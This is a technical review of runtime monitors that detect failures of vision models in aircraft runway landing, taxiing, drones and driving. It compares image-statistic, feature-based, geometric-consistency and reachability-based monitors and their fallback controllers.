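These results suggest more strongly than the nominal test that the two monitors do different jobs. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the OMS monitor. They also conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

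### A small cloud over the end of the runway

All five corruptions are global anomalies. A small cloud over the near end of the runway, where the aircraft is about to land, is a local anomaly, and the four statistics may miss it. If the cloud covers 1% of the image, it can change the average brightness or saturation by at most 1% of the full range. With 256 brightness levels, it can change the entropy by at most 0.16 bits, out of a maximum of 8. The amount of edges also changes little, since the cloud affects only the edges in and around it. Images of different airports probably vary by far more than this, so the monitor would reject the cloudy image only if one of the statistics was already close to a limit.

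The same cloud could easily cause an error. If it hides the near third of the runway and the detector draws its box around the rest, the IoU is about 0.67, below the required 0.7. The cloud would be harmless over a field beside the runway, yet the four statistics would be nearly the same in both cases.

Calculating the statistics only around the runway would reduce the dilution. The ODD monitor already has the position and attitude needed to estimate where the runway should appear. The limits would have to allow for how much small patches vary. Dario and colleagues didn't test local anomalies or local statistics.

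### Newer monitors of internal features

The box monitor was the most selective of the three on ordinary images, and newer designs address some of its weaknesses. One is that it gives only a yes or no, so an operator can't easily adjust the balance between errors and availability. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count how many features fall outside each box and use the lowest count as the anomaly score. An image whose lowest count is two out of a thousand features then scores much lower than one whose lowest count is 300, and the operator can choose where to set the threshold. Their version also monitors several layers of the network. They tested it on image classifiers and measured how well it detected unfamiliar images, not how well it detected errors.

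Valentin and colleagues monitor a different kind of runway model, which always estimates the positions of the runway's four corners, so the monitor always has an output to check. The model divides the image into 256 patches and represents each one with 384 numbers. The team breaks these representations into combinations of 512 recurring patterns. Their images came from two simulators and two satellite sources, which differ in appearance. They class a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it behaves the same way across all four sources, and otherwise as style, such as haze or colour.

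Their monitor checks which patterns are present and rejects the output if the model seems to have found too little of what it needs. In principle, it can pass an image with odd colours but clear runway edges, which a monitor of whole-image statistics can't do. It uses 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78% of those are content patterns. Its AUC was 0.96 on an artificial dataset made from runway images, but this can't be compared directly with Dario and colleagues' results.

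### Checking the output against known facts

A monitor can also check whether the output is physically possible, regardless of how unusual the image is. In *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS*, Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues propose comparing a drone's labels for streets and buildings with a trusted map. A pixel labelled "building" where the map shows a street gets a plausibility of zero. For people and cars, which aren't on the map, the plausibility depends on the surroundings, so a person on a pavement scores higher than one on a roof. But the drone needs its camera partly to find changes the map doesn't show. If a river has flooded a street and the model labels the water correctly, the map check would mark that label as implausible.

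A runway is a better reference because its shape and position rarely change. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses this reference to check a network that locates a runway's four corners and estimates the uncertainty of each. Each corner has a horizontal and a vertical position in the image, so the network produces eight measurements, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation).

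The check finds the pose that best fits the predicted corners, then calculates where the real corners would appear from that pose. If the network has put one corner in the wrong place, usually no pose fits all four, and large differences remain. The method adapts Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM), which uses spare satellite signals to find faults in GPS. With $\mathbf r$ for the remaining differences, each scaled by the predicted uncertainty, $n$ for the number of points and $m$ for the number of unknowns, ordinary errors should follow a chi-squared distribution:

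$$\lVert\mathbf r\rVert^2 \sim \chi^2_{2n-m}$$

For four corners and six unknowns, the chance that $\lVert\mathbf r\rVert^2$ exceeds a threshold $T$ is $e^{-T/2}$. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 therefore requires a threshold of about 23.

In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Valentin and colleagues simulated the same mistake across their LARD validation images, and the scores for these mistakes were clearly separate from those of normal predictions. The normal scores closely followed the theoretical distribution, although the network was slightly overconfident. They tested only this kind of mistake.

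The check misses errors that are consistent with each other. If all four corners shift in a way that matches a different pose, that pose fits them perfectly and the check detects no error. A network that picked out a parallel runway of the same size could make this kind of error.

### What a protection level bounds

Passing the geometry check doesn't show how wrong the position might still be. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adds a protection level, an upper bound on the error in one direction, such as height or distance along the runway. The chance that the error exceeds this bound while the check raises no alarm must stay below a set limit, one in 100,000 in the paper's simulations. If the protection level is higher than the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation, the system declares itself unavailable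 and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

For each direction $j$, the protection level is the sum of two terms:

$$\text{PL}_j = \Big(\max_S g_{S,j}\Big)\,\bar\lambda + k\,\sigma_j$$

The second term covers ordinary noise, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the position estimate and $k$ is about 4.6 for the chosen risk. The first term covers a fault the check has missed. A fault in a set of corners $S$ moves the position estimate and leaves a trace in $\mathbf r$. The slope $g_{S,j}$ is the worst-case movement per unit of trace, and $\bar\lambda$ is the largest trace that the check could still miss with the permitted probability. Faults with a steep slope are dangerous because they move the estimate a long way and leave little trace.

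Beyer Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with noise of one pixel in each measurement.

| Distance from runway | Points | Pose to estimate | Protection level along the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | Position and orientation | Over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | Position only | Under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | Position and orientation | Over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | Position and orientation | About 32 m |
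| 1 km | 30 | Position and orientation | Under 26 m |

The bound is loosest along the runway because moving forward changes a head-on view very little. For the full pose, the bounds on height and sideways position are much tighter, at 24 to 52 m. Taking the orientation from other instruments tightens the bounds because a change in pitch can look almost the same as movement along the runway. The bounds grow in proportion to the pixel noise, so a network with half the noise would halve them.

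These figures show another form of the availability problem. With an alert limit of 100 m along the runway, for example, the four-corner system would be unavailable at 1 km even if its actual error were small. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues set no alert limit, so they don't report how often the system would be available.

The guarantee also assumes that ordinary errors follow the predicted bell curves and that each corner has a fault rate of one in 10,000, which nobody has measured for such networks. With four corners and a full pose, the method can bound the effect of only one faulty corner at a time. It treats faults as independent, so two at once should be extremely rare. If the true rate were above about one in 800 per corner, double faults alone would exceed the risk budget, and the method could give no valid bound.

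A cloud over the near end of the runway could displace both near corners at once. At the assumed fault rate, double faults would use up the budget if only about one fault in 40 affected a second corner. The geometry check may still catch some double faults, as it did when the far end was 184 m out of place, but the protection level doesn't cover them. With five or more points, the method can include double faults, but the bound is looser. Extra points along the runway's edges help less if the same cloud hides several of them. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues plan to measure the real fault rate and test the method on LARD images.

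## Predicting when an object detector misses something

The box monitor that Dario and colleagues tested has nothing to examine when the detector misses the runway. The same problem arises with every object detector. If a detector misses a pedestrian, for example, it outputs no box or confidence score for a monitor to check.

The scores of the boxes a detector reports can be misleading about whether it missed other objects. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a detector that finds road users in laser scans. They tested whether a low maximum box score indicated a miss, but the AUC was 0.436, worse than chance. They suggest that scans with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes a high maximum score more likely.

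A classifier can still learn something about missed objects from the scores. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained one to identify driving images in which a detector had missed at least one object, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. Using features from several of the detector's internal layers instead raised the range to between 0.72 and 0.91. On the larger of their two datasets, the gain was less than 0.02.

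### Comparing the detector with a second model

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a method, KGFP, for predicting when YOLOv8l, a widely used object detector, will miss a person. KGFP runs the same image through a second model, DINO, which learned general visual features from unlabelled images. Both models stay fixed, and KGFP trains a small network to compare them.

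From YOLOv8l, KGFP takes three grids of features, which serve to detect small, medium and large objects. It brings them to the same size, lets them exchange information, adds them together and cuts the result into patches. DINO condenses the whole image into one list of 768 numbers, and KGFP mixes this list into the detector's patches. Two encoders then reduce the mixed features and the DINO list to 64 numbers each, $e_{\text{det}}$ and $e_{\text{DINO}}$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

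$$s(x) = \frac{e_{\text{det}}\cdot e_{\text{DINO}}}{\lVert e_{\text{det}}\rVert\,\lVert e_{\text{DINO}}\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The two vectors are not independent, because the mixing step adds information from DINO to $e_{\text{det}}$.

The training labels come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 64,115 training images that show people. Zimmermann and colleagues label a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8l missed anyone in it, meaning that no box with confidence of at least 0.5 matched that person with an IoU of at least 0.5. Training pushes $s$ up for safe images and down for unsafe ones, and $(1-s)/2$ is the estimated probability of a miss. Zimmermann and colleagues then set the threshold on $s$ to reject 5% of the safe images in a held-out tenth of the collection. The threshold is 0.843,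 an angle of about 33 degrees, so KGFP rejects an image when the estimated probability of a miss exceeds about 8%.

YOLOv8l had been trained on these photographs, including the held-out tenth, so it probably missed fewer people in them than it would in new ones. The false-alarm rate on new images may therefore not be 5%. Keser and Knoll avoided this problem by training their monitor on images the detector had not seen.

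### Ordinary photographs

The main test used 2,693 new COCO photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues compared KGFP with three anomaly detectors that use YOLOv8l's features and learn only from safe images. KNN measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training image, ViM measures how much of an image's features falls outside the main patterns in the training data, and GRAM checks whether correlations between features stay within their training range. Two other methods in the comparison learned from the same failure labels as KGFP. The "novel images" are drawings, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

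| Monitor | Learns from failures | People found in accepted images, ordinary / novel | AUC for unsafe images, ordinary / novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3% / 29.1% | – |
| GRAM | No | 65.4% / 29.8% | 0.525 / 0.524 |
| ViM | No | 65.5% / 32.4% | 0.533 / 0.662 |
| KNN | No | 65.1% / 32.8% | 0.543 / 0.689 |
| Classifier on DINO alone | Yes | 69.1% / 30.0% | – |
| Classifier on both models | Yes | 83.7% / 34.2% | – |
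| KGFP | Yes | 84.5% / 34.2% | 0.929 / 0.803 |

The paper doesn't report what share of the unsafe images KGFP caught, but its figures for people imply that the rejected images contained at least two-thirds of the people YOLOv8l missed. The accepted images can't contain more detected people than the whole collection does, so they hold at most 64.3/84.5, or 76%, of all the people. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for burn-scar maps, KGFP would catch about 67% of the unsafe images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and KNN would catch about 7%.

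This supports the claim that KGFP catches errors on ordinary images. The anomaly detectors performed close to chance because photographs in which YOLOv8l misses someone usually look ordinary.

It is less clear whether KGFP works because it measures disagreement between the two models. Measuring the angle added only 0.8 percentage points over an ordinary classifier given both sets of features. Replacing DINO with any of three other broadly trained models changed the result by less than one point. Zimmermann and colleagues also didn't train a classifier to predict failures from YOLOv8l's features alone, so their results don't show how much a second model adds. Keser and Knoll's monitor worked fairly well without a second model.

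KGFP may also partly recognise crowds. If YOLOv8l found each person independently with a probability of 64.3%, it would find everyone in a group of four only 17% of the time, so nearly every crowded photograph would be unsafe. The number of detected people would have been a useful baseline.

### Novel images and bad weather

Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same threshold for the novel images, as an operator without new labels would have to. On average, KGFP raised the share of people found from 29.1% to 34.2%, so YOLOv8l still missed about two in three people in the images KGFP accepted. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and novel images, which its results contradict. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. ViM did better than KGFP on sketches (34.1% against 29.5%), and KNN did slightly better on handmade objects.

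Zimmermann and colleagues also claim that KGFP ignores harmless novelty. The average AUC of 0.803 is some evidence for this, because it shows that KGFP could often tell safe images from unsafe ones within an unfamiliar collection. But the AUC can be high even if KGFP scores every image in the collection too low. They don't report the share of safe novel images that KGFP rejects at its threshold of 0.843, which would test the claim directly.

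Their argument for the design even supports the opposite conclusion. They expect the two lists of numbers to diverge whenever DINO meets something new, which would cause a false alarm if the detector could handle the new input. They reason that two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, so the threshold is nearly seven standard deviations from zero.

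However, trained networks don't produce random directions for unfamiliar images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Bao and colleagues that common corruptions make the features of CLIP, another broadly trained model, more alike. If DINO behaves the same way, many badly corrupted images would get nearly the same score, which could be on either side of the threshold.

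### When both models miss the same person

If fog completely hides a pedestrian, the detector's features and DINO's both describe an empty foggy road. Because the features match, KGFP may accept the image. It could still reject the image if it had learned that YOLOv8l often misses people in fog, but its labels come from annotators who looked at the same photographs. If they couldn't see the pedestrian either, the photograph counts as safe. A cloud that hides a burn scar would cause the same problem if the labels came from the cloudy picture.

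Partial occlusion is easier to learn from, because annotators can often mark a person whose legs are hidden. However, *PoseBench* (2026), which tests how well broadly trained models capture an object's pose, found that most of them also did worse when less of the object was visible. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, declined the least, but using it in KGFP brought no improvement.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, give the arithmetic of shared failures. If two models each fail with probability $p$, and their failures have correlation $\rho$, then

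$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each model fails on 1% of images ($p = 0.01$), two independent models would fail together on one image in 10,000. If their failures had a correlation of 0.6, they would fail together about 60 times as often.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 in pairs of small image classifiers. Using different architectures barely changed the correlation, but training the two networks on separate images lowered it from 0.71 to 0.58 for handwritten letters. This is a reason to prefer a model like DINO, which has its own training data, over a second detector trained on the same photographs.

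Separate training doesn't help when the image is ambiguous. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to label farm crops in a single overhead image with 204 wavelength bands. All ten mislabelled the same 1,156 pixels, about 3% of those tested, in all five training runs. Most of the shared errors in the run they examined came from confusing two particular classes. An eleventh model trained on the same image would probably make the same mistakes, so a monitor would need other evidence, such as a second sensor or an earlier picture.

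### Checking people by their parts

Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, tested how well a second detector can reveal people the first one missed. One monitor was a person detector with the same design as the first. Another looked for eight kinds of body part, such as heads, hands and feet. The body-part monitor raises an alarm if it finds a part that no detected person accounts for, meaning that the part's box overlaps every detected person's box by less than $\alpha A_{\text{part}}$, where $A_{\text{part}}$ is the area of the part's box and $\alpha$ is a chosen fraction.

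The table shows what share of the images with a missed person each monitor caught in a set of 11,691 COCO photographs. In the last column, one network detects both people and parts, so the missed people are those the same network failed to detect.

| Detector design | Second person detector | Separate part detector | One network for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| YOLOX | 20% | 40% | 45% |
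| Cascade R-CNN | 3% | 42% | 52% |

The second person detector mostly missed the same people as the first. It also raised fewer false alarms, on about 1% or less of the images without a miss, compared with 3 to 6% for the part-based monitors. A more sensitive setting might therefore have caught more misses, but the gap in misses caught is large.

Part checks need training images with labelled body parts, 13,483 in this case. They need a record of the detector's failures only to choose $\alpha$. An alarm shows where the missed person is, whereas KGFP gives one score for the whole image.

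The check fails if neither detector finds any trace of the person, as in thick fog. It can also fail in a crowd, where a missed person's hand may lie inside the box of a detected person standing in front, so the monitor treats the hand as accounted for. The test left out people whose boxes covered less than 2,247 pixels, about 47 by 47, so the results don't extend to distant pedestrians. The check also doesn't suit things like clouds or puddles, which have no standard parts to look for.

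### Learning from deliberately degraded images

Developers can also create failures by damaging good images. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a classifier of German speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on clean pictures. They added haze by blending each pixel $x$ with a haze colour $C$ at strength $\epsilon$:

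$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C$$

One study combined five strengths of haze with five of blur, which turned 4,110 pictures into 25 sets. Each set got one label based on the classifier's accuracy on it: drive normally at 70% or more (15 sets), slow down between 40% and 70% (7 sets), or stop below 40% (3 sets). A second network learned to predict the label from a single picture and was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "normal".

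This method needs correctly labelled signs and a list of likely faults, but no recorded failures from the road. However, the labels the monitor learns to predict describe the weather in a whole set of pictures, so they don't show whether the classifier is right about each picture. If the classifier is 71% accurate on a set the monitor should accept, even a monitor that predicts every label correctly accepts the 29% of answers that are wrong. In a "stop" set with 39% accuracy, the same monitor rejects the 39% that are right.

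There is also no reason to expect the monitor to notice a branch across the sign, because haze and blur covered every training picture evenly. Vardal and colleagues plan to study such uneven damage. The monitor also can't catch the 2% of errors on clean pictures. The test used the same 25 combinations as the training, so it doesn't show how the monitor would handle snow, glare or even an intermediate strength of haze.

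### Known failures or normal data

Yatbaz and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using the same detector features, which makes the comparison fairly clean. A nearest-neighbour score based only on scans without misses had an AUC of 0.617, while a network trained on scans with and without misses reached 0.679. Using four successive scans and only the detector's earlier layers raised the network's AUC to 0.704.

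In Zimmermann and colleagues' tests, training on failures helped much more on ordinary images than on novel ones. KGFP's lead over KNN in AUC was 0.386 on ordinary photographs but 0.114 on novel images. KGFP had learned which familiar scenes cause trouble, and many of the novel images looked nothing like those scenes. KNN did better on the novel images because unfamiliarity and failure coincided more often there. An operator could use both kinds of monitor but would then get false alarms from both, as in the runway tests.

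Developers can train a monitor on normal data without anticipating the faults, but they still need some failure labels. KNN, ViM, GRAM and the nearest-neighbour score of Yatbaz and colleagues all learned from images in which the detector had missed nothing, so someone had to check its output first. Both kinds of monitor also depend on one detector's features, so developers would have to refit them after retraining the detector.

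Monitors that use knowledge of past failures can still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the scans in which the detector misses something, the best monitor in *TRIM* would also reject 76% of the other scans. Out of 1,000 scans, it would raise about 145 justified alarms and 643 false ones. KGFP's higher AUC suggests a better trade-off, but it was measured on photographs instead of driving scans.

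Part of the difficulty is how failures are labelled. A scan or photograph counts as a failure if the detector misses anyone, whether the person is in the car's path or on a distant pavement. Yatbaz and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only objects within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Labels based on the whole system's behaviour would go further, counting a miss only if it led to a dangerous action.

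## Aircraft taxiing and anomalies defined by their consequences

In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal call an image anomalous if an aircraft that keeps acting on its vision model's output will run off the runway. How clear or familiar the image looks doesn't affect the label.

### The aircraft and its controller

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B in the flight simulator X-Plane, with a simulated camera on its right wing. It rolls down the runway at 5 m/s. From each image, a network called TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error $\hat p$, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error $\hat\theta$, which is the angle between its direction and the centreline in degrees. A simple controller converts the two estimates into a turning rate:

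$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta)$$

If the aircraft seems to be to the right of the centreline or pointing right, $u$ is negative and it turns left.

Under this formula, the same vision error can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Suppose the network always places the aircraft 4 m to the left of its true position. An aircraft that starts on the centreline will settle 4 m to the right of it, which is safe on a runway whose edge is 10 m from the centreline. If the aircraft instead starts 9 m to the right, pointing 15 degrees outwards, then with perfect estimates it swings out to about 9.9 m and comes back. With the 4 m error, it turns too gently and crosses the edge after about 1.2 seconds. An equal error in the opposite direction would make it turn back sooner.

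### Finding the states that lead to failure

Three numbers describe the aircraft's state $x$: its cross-track error, its heading error and its distance along the runway. The states from which it will leave the runway within a time $T$ form the backward reachable tube (BRT):

$$\mathcal{V} = \{x : \zeta_x(\tau) \in \mathcal{O} \text{ for some } \tau \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } T\}$$

Here $\zeta_x(\tau)$ is the aircraft's state $\tau$ seconds after it starts from $x$ under TaxiNet's control, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of states off the runway. Gupta and colleagues set $T$ to 8 seconds.

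Simulating a full run from each of a million states would take about 70 days, by the estimate of Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, an extended version of the study. The team avoids this with a method from Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They lay a grid of 101 values for each of the three variables over the states, which gives about 1.03 million grid points. At each point they render one image, run TaxiNet on it and record the steering command. They then work backwards from the end of the 8 seconds. With $l(x)$ for the distance to the runway edge (negative once the aircraft is off the runway) and $x'$ for the state a moment $\Delta t$ later, a simplified version of the calculation is

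$$V(x,t) = \min\{\,l(x),\; V(x', t+\Delta t)\,\}$$

$V$ is the aircraft's smallest distance to the edge over the remaining time. If $V$ is zero or less at the start, the state belongs to the tube.

A fourth variable would multiply the number of grid points by 101. The 2024 version adds the time of day and cloud conditions, and uses a neural network to learn $V$ without a grid. Learning $V$ this way took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 19 for the grid. Each runway also needed its own network, because training one for all five was unstable.

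Chakraborty and Bansal also calculated the tube for an aircraft with perfect vision. It was smaller but not empty, because an aircraft that is too close to the edge and pointing outwards can't turn back in time. In those states TaxiNet's estimates may be correct, so an alarm would count as false under the out-of-model-scope standard used earlier, even though the aircraft needs to brake.

### Training and testing the monitor

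Gupta and colleagues computed tubes for three airports at 9 am and 9 pm under clear and overcast skies, which gave 12 conditions. They picked 20,000 random states in each condition, rendered the images, and labelled an image anomalous if its state was in the tube. This produced 240,000 labelled images without human annotators. They then trained EfficientNet-B0, a standard image classifier, to predict the label from the image alone, because neither the aircraft's exact state nor the tube for an unfamiliar runway is available during taxiing.

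They tested the monitor on images from 5 pm, a time of day not in its training data, at the same three airports and two new ones. Recall is the share of anomalous images that the monitor flagged.

| Airport | Recall, clear / overcast | Accuracy, clear / overcast |
|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 91.5% / 92.2% | 95.9% / 97.0% |
| Atlanta | 97.4% / 95.9% | 98.2% / 98.0% |
| Eielson, Alaska | 93.2% / 93.7% | 97.7% / 98.0% |
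| Newark (new) | 96.3% / 94.2% | 96.3% / 96.7% |
| San Francisco (new) | 90.3% / 90.6% | 89.7% / 90.6% |

In one of the Grant County tests, 25.75% of the states led off the runway, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been about 74% accurate. At that base rate, the published figures imply that the monitor missed about 8% of the dangerous images and raised false alarms on 1 to 3% of the safe ones. The random states include many that a well-controlled aircraft would rarely reach, such as pointing sharply outwards near the edge, so the rates could be quite different in routine taxiing.

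Much of the monitor's success may come from detecting that the aircraft is near the edge. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, since most such states are in the tube. A baseline that used only the aircraft's position and heading would have shown how much more the monitor had learned. The monitor does seem to have learned something more, since it flagged images with runway markings that TaxiNet mistakes for the centreline. It also accepted a night image of a scene that it flagged by day, because the lit runway lights help TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position.

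Darkness sometimes helped TaxiNet in other ways. From one starting state at Grant County, it followed a marking at the side of the runway in the morning and left the runway, but at night it couldn't detect the marking and taxied safely. From another state it failed only at night, when it could no longer detect the centreline. Cloud made little difference to which starting states led to failure. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to a preprocessing step that averages neighbouring pixels, which reduces the effect of changes in colour. A monitor that rejected every dark or overcast image would have stopped many safe runs.

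Most of the monitor's mistakes were on states close to the boundary of the tube, where two nearly identical images can have different labels. It also did badly on yellow lines that caused TaxiNet to make errors at a test airport, because none of the training runways had such lines.

The 2024 version sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, the method described earlier for satellite classifiers. The team calibrated it only on images that lead to failure, aiming to catch 99.5% of them. The monitor raises an alarm when it estimates at least a 1.9% chance of failure. Average recall rose from 98.0% to 99.2%, but average accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8%. In San Francisco under a clear sky, recall rose only from 99.4% to 99.9%, while accuracy fell from 84.8% to 72.3%. Nearly all the errors there were false alarms. Recall reached the 99.5% target in only five of the ten test conditions.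 None of the calibration images came from the evening or from the new airports, so the conformal guarantee didn't cover these tests.

The labels are also specific to one controller. When the team retrained TaxiNet on images from failed runs, the set of failure states shrank by 20%, though the new network did worse in some states at Atlanta. Any such change to the controller alters the tube, so developers have to recompute it and retrain the monitor.

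### Why prediction error raises the wrong alarms

Gupta and colleagues compared the tube with the states that two other methods would flag. One method flags an image when the error in TaxiNet's estimates exceeds a threshold, and the other when the estimates of an ensemble of five TaxiNets disagree.

A threshold on prediction error flagged some harmless states. In those states the network's error was large, but the controller corrected the aircraft's path as later images arrived, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. The threshold also missed some dangerous states, in which a small early error still ended with the aircraft off the runway. A small steering mistake can carry an aircraft to a place where it has less room or where a misleading marking comes into view. Changing the threshold didn't help, since a lower one flags more harmless states and a higher one misses more dangerous ones.

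The five networks had similar problems. They agreed on a wrong estimate in one corner of the map, so the method raised no alarm there, and they disagreed in places near the centre where the aircraft was in no danger. The 2024 version adds SCOD, which flags an input when the network's output depends on the weights in ways that its outputs for the training images did not. SCOD matched the tube better than the other two methods but was still wrong over much of the left half of the map.

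The comparison somewhat favours the new monitor, because the tube is both its training target and the standard for judging its rivals. Gupta and colleagues present the comparison as maps for individual runways and don't report recall or accuracy for the alternatives. The argument against prediction error doesn't depend on those figures, though, because simulated runs from the disputed states ended as the tube predicted.

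### How quickly the fallback acts

Gupta and colleagues also tested a fallback in which the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s each time the monitor rejects an image and returns to normal control when the monitor accepts one. A single false alarm therefore barely slows the aircraft, whereas in the pedestrian simulation described earlier, one alarm ended the trip.

The drawback is that the aircraft brakes slowly. The full system handles 25 images a second, so even continuous alarms slow the aircraft by only 0.25 m/s each second. Stopping from 5 m/s would take 20 seconds and 50 m. In the earlier example of an aircraft 9 m from the centreline, the fallback would have reduced its speed by about 0.3 m/s before it crossed the edge.

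With the fallback, the share of states that led off the runway fell from 25.75% to 18.24%, a reduction of 29%. The 2024 version reduced it to 14.83%. Some of this improvement may only be delay, because a slower aircraft can still be on the runway when the time horizon ends and leave it afterwards. The simulation may also overstate the fallback's benefit. The simulated aircraft's turning rate doesn't depend on speed, so slowing down tightens the turn, whereas a real aircraft steering with its nosewheel turns more slowly as it loses speed.

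The monitor's labels assume a speed of 5 m/s, and a single image doesn't show how fast the aircraft is moving. A state that is dangerous at 5 m/s may be safe at 2 m/s, but the monitor would still raise an alarm. Once the aircraft has stopped, its camera keeps producing the same image, so the alarm could continue and keep the aircraft on the runway until someone intervened, even if other aircraft needed to use it.

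Chakraborty and colleagues also tried steering by a simulated GPS signal after an alarm, which shrank the set of failure states considerably. However, the simulated signal was accurate to about a metre and a degree, so the aircraft could steer by it all the time.

The stopping distance depends on the speed $v$, the delay $t_d$ before braking starts and the deceleration $a$:

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

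With a one-second delay and a deceleration of 1 m/s², an aircraft at 5 m/s needs 17.5 m to stop. If it is pointing 15 degrees outwards, it moves 4.5 m closer to the edge while stopping. At half the speed, it needs 5.6 m to stop and moves 1.5 m closer. An alarm is useful only if it comes while the aircraft is still at least that far from the edge.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing demonstration that uses this kind of calculation. The system chooses between three commands, "normal", "slow" and "halt", based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Separate monitors use GPS, inertial sensors and computer vision, so the decision doesn't depend on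 one camera. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a summary of the same project, reports that the system stayed safe when the network had defects.

### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

Stopping is safe for an aircraft on an empty runway, but a drone that lands as soon as its camera fails might come down on a busy road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, therefore plan the fallback before any alarm. They define a recovery set of states in which the system can remain safe without its vision model, such as an aircraft stopped on the runway or a drone landed beside the road.

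At every step, their controller makes two plans that begin with the same action. One continues the mission, and the other reaches the recovery set using only sensors that still work without the vision model. The controller takes the action only if the second plan is feasible. In a simulation, a drone with this controller had to cross a road. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had a feasible plan to land on the far side. A drone that looked for a landing plan only after its vision failed crashed on the road.

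They also tested the monitor in the X-Plane taxiing task. They trained the vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then ran it on runs where rain, snow or darkness could degrade visibility partway through. The anomaly score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and an alarm made the aircraft brake to a stop. They defined a vision fault as an error of more than 1.3 m in position or 7 degrees in heading.

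To set the threshold, they recorded 100 runs and looked at the anomaly score at the first vision fault in each. If $n$ of these runs contain a fault and $\delta$ is the chosen risk, the chance of missing the first fault in a new run is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 49 faults, the second term is 2%. The limit applies to a whole run, whereas the 99.5% target of Chakraborty and colleagues applies to single images. The limit holds only if the new runs have the same mix of weather as the recorded ones.

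In 900 test runs, the rate of missed faults stayed within the limit. The monitor stopped almost no runs without a vision fault, even with a total risk as low as 5%. With a risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of those the monitor stopped would otherwise have left it. Reconstruction error worked well here because heavy weather made both the images unusual and the network's estimates wrong. The remaining stops, up to a fifth, were needless by Gupta and colleagues' standard, though most must have followed a real vision fault. This system can't return to normal control after an alarm, so each needless stop ends the run.

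### Correcting the estimate

Another approach keeps the vehicle moving but makes it act on a more cautious estimate of its state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested this on a simulated car that follows another car along a lane. Vision networks estimate the car's heading, its distance from the lane's centre and its distance from the car ahead.

First, they collected 5,000 pairs of true states and vision estimates in 20 kinds of weather. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, to work back from an estimate to the true states that could have produced it. While the car drives, they sample this network many times to get a set of possible states $M^{-1}(y)$ for the estimate $y$. They then pass the riskiest one to the controller:

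$$\hat x = \underset{x \,\in\, M^{-1}(y)\,\cap\, R}{\arg\max}\; J(x)$$

$R$ is a set of states in which a controller with perfect vision can keep the car safe, and $J$ is a risk score that rises as the car approaches the lane's edge or the car ahead. If the vision networks estimate a gap of 20 m but the true gap could be from 12 to 25 m, the controller acts as if the gap were 12 m.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe under three assumptions. The controller must be safe with perfect vision, the set of possible states must contain the true one, and any action that is safe in the riskiest state must be safe in the less risky ones. The third assumption is easier to satisfy for braking than for steering. A car that brakes early enough for a 12 m gap also brakes early enough for a 25 m gap. But if the car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from the slightly riskier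 edge could take it over the other one.

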